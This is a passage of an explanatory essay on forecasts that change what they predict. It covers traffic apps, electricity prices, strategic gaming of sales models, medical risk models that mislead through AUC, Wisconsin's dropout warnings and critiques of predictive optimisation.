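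People fail in this way too. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the median variance of human orders was about 20, close to the agents' figure, but the average was 8,434 because a few players placed huge orders. The agents' averages were between 29 and 58. Together with the student team that spent $208,920, this comparison suggests that language models have fewer extreme failures in the Beer Game than inexperienced people do.

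Many companies, however, would be replacing a restocking formula, not a team of students, and the agents did poorly against formulas. The fixed rule was cheaper than all four of Joo and colleagues' chains in normal weather, and the agents' chain scored lower than the fixed rules in five of Amar's six comparisons. A formula also gives the same order whenever it receives the same numbers. The case for an agent is stronger where it can use information that a formula can't, such as a supplier's email or a storm bulletin, but the typhoon experiment tested that ability and found no benefit. A company could let the formula place the orders and the agent adjust them only within a narrow range, which would keep some of the flexibility and limit the cost of a bad decision.

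## Forecasts that crowds follow or falsify

The typhoon warnings raised costs because several companies reacted to the same forecast at once. A traffic forecast can reach many thousands of drivers, so if an app reports that one of two parallel roads is clear, enough drivers can switch to that road to jam it.

### Two roads and an old report

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 lorries shuttle between a port and a depot along two identical roads, A and B. Traffic flows best with 500 on each, but A starts with 580. On each trip, drivers take the same road as last time unless an app's report leads them to switch. If everyone uses the app, three drivers leave the busier road for every two lorries above 500 that the app reports there. If 40% use it, 40% as many switch.

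| Drivers using the app | Age of the app's data | Lorries on road A, trip by trip |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Latest trip | 580, 460, 520, 490, 505: settles |
| 40% | Latest trip | 580, 532, 513, 505, 502: settles |
| 100% | One trip older | 580, 460, 340, 400, 640, 790, 580, 145: swings grow |
| 40% | One trip older | 580, 532, 484, 465, 474, 496, 511, 514: settles |

In the third row, the second switch sends drivers the wrong way. Road A is down to 460 lorries and needs more, but the app still shows 580, so another 120 drivers leave. With data one trip older, the swings grow if more than two thirds of drivers use the app. That threshold falls to about 41% with data two trips older and about 30% with data three trips older.

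Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021), in *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, found the same pattern in a more realistic model. Cars arrive at a steady rate, each road slows as it fills, and most drivers choose the road the app reports as faster. With current data, a small imbalance between the roads dies out as long as they have room for the traffic. When the app's data is delayed beyond a critical point, traffic swings between the roads more and more strongly until both jam. In one example, this happened when cars arrived at only about 85% of the rate the two roads could carry.

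Some delay is unavoidable, because an app can't measure how long a road takes to drive until a car has driven it. Averaging over a longer period makes drivers react less to each peak, but it also makes the information older. Krall and colleagues found that longer averaging helped when the data were already old and did harm when the data were nearly current.

They also simulated a grid of streets in which only some drivers had information and the rest chose among the shortest routes at random. With nearly current data, the grid could carry the most traffic when everyone was informed. When the data lagged by five or 15 times the time it takes to drive one empty street, the grid could carry more with some drivers uninformed. But with too few informed drivers, the central streets became overloaded. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*,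 also found that general use of routing apps can make congestion oscillate, and proposed slowing the rate at which drivers react.

### Guidance that allows for the drivers' reaction

Another remedy is to forecast the traffic that will exist after drivers have heard the forecast. Bottom (2000), in *Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance*, describes this as a loop with three steps:

1. A traffic forecast determines the messages that drivers receive.
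2. The messages determine how drivers divide among the routes.
3. Their routes determine the traffic.

The guidance is consistent if the traffic in step 3 matches the forecast in step 1. This match is the fixed point of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, applied to every road and every minute of the forecast. *Anticipatory Route Guidance Problem* (Bottom, Kachani and Perakis, 2006) describes the aim as keeping messages from becoming "self-defeating prophecies".

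A traffic centre can search for consistent guidance by simulating the loop many times, but the search can oscillate just as real traffic does. In *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas*, the software moved trips to the faster of two routes, which became the slower in the next round. The modellers reduced the swings by re-routing a smaller share of trips. Bottom instead averaged the results of successive rounds and found consistent guidance in all his tests with moderate randomness. When drivers' choices were highly random, the results varied too much to guide drivers reliably.

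A traffic centre might recalculate its guidance every 15 minutes for the hour ahead, but a more exact calculation takes longer, so drivers get the guidance later. Consistent guidance can also be an accurate forecast of a bad jam.

To predict the reaction, the centre must know how many people are travelling and where to, who will receive each message and where on the road, and how they will respond. Bottom uses the example of a motorway sign to show what can go wrong. In the example, 100 cars set out for the same destination each minute. Normally 25 take route 1, 25 route 2 and 50 route 3. Routes 1 and 2 share a first stretch, which ends at the sign. An accident then cuts the capacity of route 1 to 10 cars a minute.

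A model that assumes every driver knows about the accident predicts that only 40 cars will reach the sign, so the centre diverts 75% of them to route 2, which would leave 10 on route 1. But drivers learn of the accident only at the sign, so 50 arrive as usual. About 13 of them continue on route 1, and the queue grows until it blocks the sign and route 2 as well. If the centre had known which drivers didn't know about the accident, it would have diverted 80%, and traffic would have kept moving.

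### How people respond to recommendations

In *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, Helbing, Schönhof and Kern ran a laboratory game in which nine people repeatedly chose between two options, each of which paid less the more people chose it. When six chose the first and three the second, both paid 10 points. Players who saw only what each option had paid kept switching anyway, and usually too many switched at once.

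Play became much steadier when each player instead saw what they would have earned by switching, allowing for the effect of their own move. At the balance point, switching would have earned 4 or 6 points instead of 10, so staying put was clearly better. Showing players this figure raised average earnings about three times as much as showing them the points each option had given.

The experimenters then gave individual recommendations, telling just enough players to switch and the rest to stay. This reduced overreaction the most, even though the payoffs kept changing. Players followed about 92% of recommendations to stay. They followed recommendations to switch less often, and less still when earlier ones had proved unreliable.

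A planner can allow for such refusals. Suppose road A has 600 lorries and road B has 400, and the planner wants 500 on each. If 92% of drivers obey a message to stay and 60% obey a message to switch, it should ask about 162 drivers on road A to switch. If it asks only 100, the net shift will be 68 lorries instead of the 100 needed.

Whether drivers follow a recommended route also depends on the trip. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes*, interviewed 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan. The drivers followed the app's route when they were in a hurry, but many otherwise preferred roads they knew. A compliance rate measured in one setting may therefore be wrong in another.

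### Navigation apps in three Italian cities

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took recommended routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom and raised the share of drivers following them from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. The other drivers took routes that deviated at random from the fastest one.

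As more drivers followed a service, traffic concentrated on fewer roads. When everyone followed it, the number of road segments in use fell by 12% to 14% in Florence, 4% to 7% in Milan and 10% to 14% in Rome. The effect on carbon dioxide emissions in heavy traffic varied more. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19% to 22% when everyone used them. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 20% to 70% of drivers used a service, depending on the service. Beyond certain levels of use, four services raised emissions above the level without any app, by as much as 9.1% for Bing Maps. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, showed the same general pattern as the others.

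On an artificial grid where all cars had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling as routes converged, so concentration was not harmful in itself. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, the benefit levelled off.

These simulations used routes based on typical traffic, so the apps never reacted to jams they had caused. Cornacchia and colleagues expect a live feedback loop to make concentration worse. It might, but live data could also send drivers away from a crowded road, and with long enough delays this could produce the swings in Krall and colleagues' model. The results are good evidence that apps can crowd drivers onto the same roads, but they provide little evidence about whether traffic would oscillate.

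### Cars and heaters that follow one price

An electricity price published in advance can attract demand much as a report of a clear road attracts traffic. Electric cars, home batteries and heat pumps can all wait for the cheapest hour, and if they all do, they create a new peak then.

*Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rural German network in which 99 homes and small businesses share one transformer. In the main case, 30% had an electric car, 30% a heat pump and 30% solar panels. The table gives the highest load in a winter week.

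| How cars and heat pumps run | Peak load, as a share of the transformer's rating |
|---|---|
| None installed | 38% |
| Cars start at 18:00, or on arrival if later | 138% |
| Cars start at random times around 18:00 | 79% |
| Each device minimises its own cost, given the same prices | 253% |
| A central program minimises cost within the transformer's limit | 102% |
| A central program minimises the peak | 38% |

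The cars drove the same trips and charged the same amount in every case, so the difference between 79% and 253% came from timing. Varying the size and efficiency of the heat pumps lowered the highest peak by only 1% to 3%, because the pumps still ran in the same cheap hours. Adding a network fee that was lower from midnight to 6:00 never reduced the peak by more than 10%, and in 99 of the 104 weeks tested, the peak fell within those hours.

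Hein and colleagues used past prices, which stay the same however many cars charge. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, argues that this assumption exaggerates the problem. When millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, the wholesale price in that hour rises, and it becomes cheaper for some of them to charge at another time. Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of which had a car that charged in response to prices. Adjusted for the extra electricity that cars use, the local peak rose by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% with prices that responded to the charging. Without the adjustment, the increase with responsive prices was about a quarter. Of the 38 simulation studies that Hirth reviewed, 34 treated prices as fixed.

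Hirth's price is the electricity market's version of consistent guidance, because it is still correct after the cars respond to it. It depends on a similar assumption, that retailers correctly anticipate how their customers will respond. Hirth notes anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not. The price is also national, so it does not reflect the load on a local transformer. If cars were concentrated in a quarter of neighbourhoods, the peak there would rise by about three quarters even with responsive prices. Hein and colleagues' result is therefore a better guide to a district that adopts electric cars early than to a country where everyone has them.

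Field evidence confirms that new peaks occur. In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with electric-car owners that lower off-peak prices moved charging out of the busy hours but created larger "shadow peaks" later. Managing the charging centrally solved the coordination problem. Five of the six empirical studies in Hirth's review found a new peak.

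Staggering gives households different cheap hours, and randomising assigns their start times by chance. In a South Australian simulation that Hirth reviews, charging at the start of a shared cheap period overloaded 34 of 56 transformers, compared with 5 under a flat price, and staggered start times prevented the overloads. In an American simulation, cars that started charging as soon as the price fell raised the residential peak by 20%, while random start times lowered it by 5%. With either method, some cars must charge outside the cheapest minutes, which costs more. Central control can achieve more, but households must give up control of their chargers.

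### Changing the data to get a better forecast

In the examples so far, drivers and car owners responded honestly to a forecast. Other people change the data to get the forecast they want, as the resellers did with phantom orders. Strategic classification is the theory of how people change their measured features to get a better result from a model. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters gave the theory its standard form in *Strategic Classification* (2016). The planner first announces a rule, and each person then makes the change that benefits them most after accounting for the effort and expense. The planner tries to choose the rule that will be most accurate after people have made these changes.

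Suppose a marketplace forecasts sales with a model that uses page views, and stores a product near customers if the forecast is at least 100 sales a week. Nearby storage is worth $200 to a seller, and fake page views cost $5 for each sale they add to the forecast. A seller can add up to 40 sales without losing money, so any product whose forecast would be at least 60 without fake views can qualify.

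The marketplace can respond by raising the cutoff to 140, so that only products with an honest forecast of at least 100 get in, as it originally intended. But a seller whose honest forecast is 100 must spend $200 on fake views to qualify, which uses up the whole benefit. The rule is accurate only because good sellers buy fake views too, and only if everyone pays the same price for them. A seller who can buy views at half the price can add 80 units and get in with an honest forecast of 60.

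Some changes improve sales as well as the forecast. A seller who lowers the price may attract more page views and more sales, so the higher forecast comes true. Fake views raise the forecast but not sales, at least until the better storage brings in some buyers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cover both cases by letting a model affect people's features as well as their outcomes. A marketplace can discourage fakery by relying on features that are hard to change without changing the outcome, such as completed sales that customers don't return. Keeping the rule secret also makes cheating harder, but it leaves honest sellers unsure how to improve.

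### False jams and corrupted demand data

People have put false information into live traffic maps. In 2014, students at the Technion in Israel made the navigation app Waze show a traffic jam that did not exist, as a supervised project. In 2016, *The Washington Post* reported that a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, had filed false reports to keep through traffic off his street, until Waze caught him. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he pulled a handcart full of phones through Berlin and Google Maps showed the streets as congested. The Technion and Berlin cases were demonstrations, and all three cases are weak evidence of how many drivers false data diverts.

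The best-known research on corrupted electricity forecasts comes from computer experiments. Jian Luo, Tao Hong and Shu-Cherng Fang (2018) randomly altered past demand figures and tested four kinds of forecasting model. Some were less affected than others, but none gave satisfactory forecasts once the alterations were large. Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang (2019) instead altered the weather data fed to a model. They could push its demand forecasts up or down, which raised costs or led to power cuts in a simulated grid. Neither study shows that anyone has corrupted a working utility's forecasts in these ways.

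A false message can also target the crowd directly. Gururaghav Raman and colleagues (2020) studied fake offers of cheap electricity at busy times. They asked people whether they would act on such messages and pass them on, then used the answers in a simulation of London. In the simulation, the offers could cause blackouts if the grid was already heavily loaded. Hirth's price feedback would not prevent this, because the fake price, unlike a real one, does not rise as people respond to it.

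### Defences that assume honest mistakes

Averaging many reports works well when their errors are independent. Suppose 40 phones on a road report an average speed of 50 km/h, each with a typical error of 10 km/h. The typical error of their average is only 1.6 km/h. If someone adds 10 false reports of stationary cars, the average falls to 40 km/h, because the false reports' errors are all in the same direction. The median, or middle value, changes much less, but it also fails once more than half the reports are false. Fewer false reports are needed to reach that point on a quiet road, where there are few genuine ones. Averaging over time can prolong the error, since false reports stay in the average after they stop arriving.

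Randomising is a partial defence. If only 30% of drivers receive a diversion message, a false report of a jam will divert fewer of them. But this does not show that the report is false, and random charging times do not help if an attacker controls the chargers and can ignore the schedule. Consistent guidance fails because it can start from a jam that does not exist, even if it correctly predicts how drivers will react.

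Retraining can reduce errors when a crowd's habits change and then settle, but an adversary can change tactics after each retraining. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a self-defeating loop in which people adapt to evade a detector and its operator has to keep retraining it.

Defending against deliberate manipulation requires checking where the data come from. A traffic service can compare phone reports with road sensors that the same person is unlikely to control, make it hard to create many accounts, and limit how far any one group of new accounts can move the forecast. A utility can compare its weather data with a second supplier's and have a person review a forecast that changes sharply without an obvious cause. These checks can delay the response to a real accident or cold snap. But if the service skips them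 and sends false alarms, honest users may stop following its advice, as Helbing and colleagues' players did when recommendations to switch proved unreliable.

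## Forecasts that decide who gets treatment or help

Patients and school pupils often can't see a forecast and decide whether to follow it, as drivers can with a traffic forecast, because a doctor or a school acts on it for them. If help goes only to people on one side of a cutoff, those on the other side may do worse without it, and their poor outcomes will seem to confirm the forecast.

### How an accurate forecast can harm patients

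*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. It uses past records to build a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy helped most.

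The centre then checks the model's AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of how well a model ranks people. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose the centre sees 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group.

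| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

When the centre treated everyone, 60% of survivors and 40% of those who died had slow-growing tumours. In a random pair of one survivor and one patient who died, the survivor has the higher forecast 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and the forecasts tie 48% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. Under the new policy, 75% of survivors and a third of those who died had slow-growing tumours. The survivor has the higher forecast in 50% of pairs and ties in about 42%, so the AUC rises to 0.71. The model appears to have improved even though twenty more patients have died.

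A calibration check would flag the problem at first, because the model forecast 40% survival for the fast-growing group and only 20% survived. But if the centre then retrains the model, the new one will forecast 20% and the same patients will go untreated. This harmful model will be stable and will pass both checks from then on. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be forecast accurately, however the forecasts influence the data, and shows that these accurate forecasts are often undesirable.

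Van Amsterdam and colleagues use a deliberately simple setting to work out when AUC misleads. The treatment, the outcome and the patient's feature each have two possible values. Before using the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose forecast is above a cutoff, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so a higher AUC means that the gap between the groups has widened, either because the better-off group improved or because the worse-off group declined.

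| Treated before | Treated with the model | If AUC rises, the model was | If AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | harmful | beneficial |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | beneficial | harmful |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | beneficial | harmful |
| No one | Patients at high risk | harmful | beneficial |

The radiotherapy example is in the first row. These results don't depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so even a thorough validation before launch can't show that patients will benefit. In numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised AUC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects.

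Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, and their models use many features, so the table doesn't apply to them directly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer it as a way to look for past harm, not as a test for new models. They also describe a real practice with a similar structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This harms patients only if the treatment would have helped them, which a survival forecast doesn't measure.

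Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated once doctors act on it, then every group's outcomes stay the same. Either doctors treat the group as before, or the change in treatment has no effect. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly too strong, because treatments have drawbacks that a survival forecast leaves out. If the cancer centre had instead stopped treating the group with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects.

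### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a heart attack, another 100 have a 10% risk, and none receives preventive treatment. A model that separates the two groups has an AUC of 0.70. Doctors then treat the high-risk group and cut its risk to 20%. Twenty patients avoid a heart attack, and the AUC falls to about 0.60. If the treatment had cut the risk to 10%, the AUC would be 0.50, no better than guessing. If the hospital then dropped the model because of its poor accuracy, the number of heart attacks would rise again.

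*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives hospital examples of both effects. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted can prompt care that prevents it. A forecast of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes death more likely. A hospital could therefore have a readmission model that looks worse than it is and a mortality model that looks better than it is.

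### Retraining in a simulated hospital

A successful warning also leaves a misleading record. A patient arrives with signs that usually precede death, the model flags the danger, and the doctors save the patient. The database now links those signs with survival, and the next model learns from that data.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with data on 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two hospital systems, in New York and Boston. In their first scenario, a model forecasts death after admission to intensive care:

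1. They divided the Boston records into ten periods of equal length and trained the model on one period.
2. They simulated its use in the next period. Among patients who died and whom the model had correctly flagged, they changed a fixed share to survivors, as if the warning had saved them. The share ranged from 5% to 75%.
3. They changed up to 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe into deaths, to represent neglect of people with reassuring forecasts.
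4. They retrained the model on the altered records, set its cutoff to catch 90% of deaths, and repeated the process.

When only 5% of flagged patients were saved, one round of retraining lowered the model's AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, meaning the model wrongly flagged 73 of every 100 survivors, up from 56. Performance levelled off after one or two rounds.

In the second scenario, the New York hospitals use a model that forecasts kidney injury and later build another that forecasts death. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death, so the first model changes the second one's training data. When the first model's warnings worked for 5% of the patients it correctly flagged, 18 of 1,074 deaths disappeared from the records, and the second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. When they worked for half, 185 deaths disappeared and specificity fell to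 0.54. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which summarises the journal version of the study, reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% of its original value in the first scenario and by 8% to 15% in the second.

A third scenario used several models at once. Acting on one model's forecast changed the patient's condition, which could make the other models' forecasts outdated.

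The losses are surprisingly large for so few changed records, and they don't grow much when the warnings save ten times as many patients. The neglect rule may explain part of this, because it adds deaths among patients who looked safe, and a model that must still catch 90% of deaths then has to flag many more healthy-looking people. Vaid and colleagues chose the rates of rescue and neglect themselves, so the study shows that retraining can backfire but doesn't measure how much it does in a working hospital.

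They tried two remedies. One gave the model data on which patients' care had changed because of a forecast, and the other left those patients out of the training data. Neither fully restored performance. Both require a record of who acted on which forecast. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whom forecasts affect.

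Retraining can still help when the forecasts aren't what caused the change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* used emergency-department records from 2018 to 2023, and the original model performed worst between 2020 and 2022. Retraining twice a year raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Because the simulation replayed past records, it left out any effect of the forecasts on patients, so it can't show whether the problem Vaid and colleagues describe would have cancelled this gain.

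Scotland already uses a score called SPARRA to forecast emergency hospital admissions, and family doctors can see the scores from version 3. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* warns that the doctors' responses to these scores may complicate the move to version 4. If doctors' extra care kept high-scoring patients out of hospital, a model trained on the results would underestimate how likely those patients were to be admitted without that care.

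Hospitals often can't tell how much their forecasts have changed patient care. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes the use of a model from the doctor's decision and from the treatment the patient receives. A doctor may modify the recommendation, or the hospital may not carry out the decision, so the same model and cutoff can lead to different results in different places. Medical records may not show whether a doctor used the model.

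Evidence on patients' outcomes is also scarce. Of the 20 studies in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, only two evaluated tools after clinical deployment. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reviewed models that forecast whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth, and found that nobody had tested how any of them affected decisions or outcomes. The one large trial of a related tool, which ranks embryos, did not show that the tool was at least about as good as the alternative.

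### Dropout forecasts in Wisconsin schools

Schools provide better evidence of what forecasts about individuals achieve. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Each year it forecast every middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 features such as test scores, family income and race. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 pupils in four year groups.

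The system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. But its probabilities were much too pessimistic. Among White pupils given about a 35% chance of graduating, 80% did. Successful help would also make pupils graduate more often than forecast, but the gap of 45 percentage points is far larger than any effect that Perdomo and colleagues found plausible.

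The errors also differed by race. Among non-White pupils with forecasts of about 60%, 80% graduated. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest forecasts first would therefore have reached White pupils before equally at-risk non-White pupils.

Perdomo and colleagues measured whether the high-risk label helped by using a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. The system labelled a pupil high-risk if the forecast plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785. Pupils close to the cutoff on either side were nearly identical, but the state advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first, so any jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is probably due to the label.

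| Change of label | Pupils near the line | Estimated change in graduation, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain of about five points would be valuable, since it is roughly the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no gain. Perdomo and colleagues included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, so districts that never looked at the forecasts don't explain the weak result. The estimates apply only to pupils near the lines. If counsellors had a fixed amount of time, some of the gain may also have come from moving help away from pupils who just missed the high-risk label.

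Experiments elsewhere have been little more encouraging. A randomised trial of early-warning systems in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes it measured. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual forecasts. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about each pupil's school and district, such as its size, budget and average test scores. From a test set of about 40,000 pupils, they selected the 11% with the lowest forecasts from each model. Of the pupils selected using all the data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected using only school and district facts.

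They argue that this difference hardly matters for targeting help. A year group has about 65,000 pupils, so 11% is 7,150. If help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, either list produces about 360 more graduates. This assumes that help works equally well for both groups. If help enabled one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, the individual list would produce about a fifth more graduates than the school-based list, because it contains 39 such pupils per 100 instead of 32. But the school-based list could also produce more graduates than the individual list, since its pupils had higher attendance and test scores and may have been easier to help. The study had no data to show which list would do better.

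School-based targeting is cheaper and allows help that no pupil can receive alone, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that it was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Its main drawback is that it misses struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of the test pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were outside the school-based high-risk group.

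The approach works in Wisconsin because the state's schools are so unequal. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues caution against assuming that the approach would also work in places such as New York City. In Wisconsin, though, individual forecasts added little to what officials could learn from school and district statistics. The harder problem was finding help that worked.

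### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly against individual forecasts. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to forecast people's future outcomes and make decisions about those people. This definition excludes patrol allocation, which concerns places, and would also exclude a list of schools.

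They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with serious consequences for people's lives. These include tools for bail, child-protection investigations, hiring, loans and life insurance. The developers commonly claimed that their systems were accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that seven problems undermine those claims:

| Problem | Example |
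|---|---|
| Good forecasts may not lead to good decisions | Setting higher bail because of a forecast of reoffending can make reoffending more likely |
| The data measure a substitute for the real goal | Optum's ImpactPro forecasts healthcare costs to find people with medical needs, but people with poor access to care may cost less |
| The training data don't match the people the model judges | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
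| Social outcomes are hard to forecast | COMPAS, which US courts use to forecast reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice |
| Technical fixes can't remove differences in performance between groups | Oregon dropped a child-protection tool after critics reported racial bias in a similar one |
| Proper appeals use up the time that automation saves | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often from incorrect data that they couldn't challenge |
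| People adapt to the rule | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidney health |

A model can perform unequally across groups even when it is calibrated for each of them. Suppose a calibrated model gives everyone either a 60% or a 20% risk of reoffending, and the court detains people at 60%. In group A, 50 of every 100 people are in the higher category, and in group B, 25 are. The court then detains 20 of the 60 people in group A who would not have reoffended, or 33%, but only 10 of 70 in group B, or 14%. The forecasts are equally well calibrated for both groups, but people who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to be detained if they belong to group A. When groups differ in their actual rates, no imperfect calibrated model can avoid differences of this general kind.

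Wang and colleagues checked all eight systems for the seven problems and found concrete or partial evidence in all 56 combinations. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, so developers would have to show that their system avoids the problems. The paper comes with 27 questions for them to answer. The standard depends on the stakes, so a travel agency that forecasts who wants a holiday would have to justify much less than a court that uses forecasts to detain people.

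The 56 combinations are weaker evidence than they appear. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems for their importance and documentation, so the sample isn't random. What they count as partial evidence can be research on a similar system or their own analysis. They attribute much of the missing evidence to developers' secrecy. That is a fair complaint, but secrecy doesn't show how serious a problem is.

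The evidence on limits to prediction is mixed. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) found that models forecast hundreds of life outcomes poorly. Wisconsin's forecasts ranked pupils well, but their benefit remained in doubt. The Wisconsin study is therefore stronger evidence of the first problem in the table than of the fourth.

Critics also cite a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software. The company claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, hundreds of US hospitals used the model, and the study found that it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that effective warnings could also lower a model's measured accuracy. This effect is unlikely to be the main explanation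 for Epic's results. If a model flagged 80 of every 100 patients who would otherwise develop sepsis, it would appear to miss two thirds of cases only if its alerts prevented sepsis in 70 of those 80.

### Human decisions and forecasts of benefit

A court or hospital that stops using forecasts still has to make decisions, and human decision-makers face many of the same problems. A judge's bail decision can change the chance of reoffending whether or not software influenced it. A doctor who stops treating patients because they seem hopeless can cause the same harm as the radiotherapy model, often without recording a forecast that anyone can check.

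Wang and colleagues set out this defence themselves. Human judgement can be inconsistent, costly and biased, and people needn't state their goals. Written rules often rely on crude categories, and officials rarely test whether the rules work. A model at least has an explicit target, and investigators can measure its errors. They also acknowledge that formal models can make discrimination more visible, as in the investigation of COMPAS.

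If untrained people forecast reoffending as well as COMPAS does, accuracy gives no clear reason to prefer either the software or human judgement. A simple model with two features also nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. These results favour a short public formula, which a defendant could understand and challenge, over both secret software and unaided judgement.

Another defence, from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is that some decisions need only a forecast. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so a good rain forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem like this, because the best action always depended on its effects. They do accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would also cause serious harms. A fair test would therefore compare people's outcomes with and without the forecasts, for example by giving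 randomly chosen clinicians access to them, as van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

Planners can avoid the mistake in the radiotherapy case by forecasting the effect of treatment instead of the outcome. The average effect among people with the same features is called the conditional average treatment effect. In the radiotherapy case, it is zero for slow-growing tumours and 20 percentage points for fast-growing ones.

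| Who gets radiotherapy | Patients treated | Survivors | AUC of the survival forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Those with the best chance of survival | 100 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Those who benefit most | 100 | 100 | 0.60 |

Treating only the patients who benefit most saves as many lives as treating everyone and uses half as many treatments. A hospital that chose its policy by AUC would choose the one with the most deaths.

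A related approach is to forecast what would happen without treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* discusses basing transplant priority partly on how soon patients would die without one. This measures need, but the patients in greatest need may not benefit most from a transplant. Forecasting a better outcome also doesn't solve some of the problems critics raised. The rejected kidney score took account of life after a transplant and still gave patients a bad incentive.

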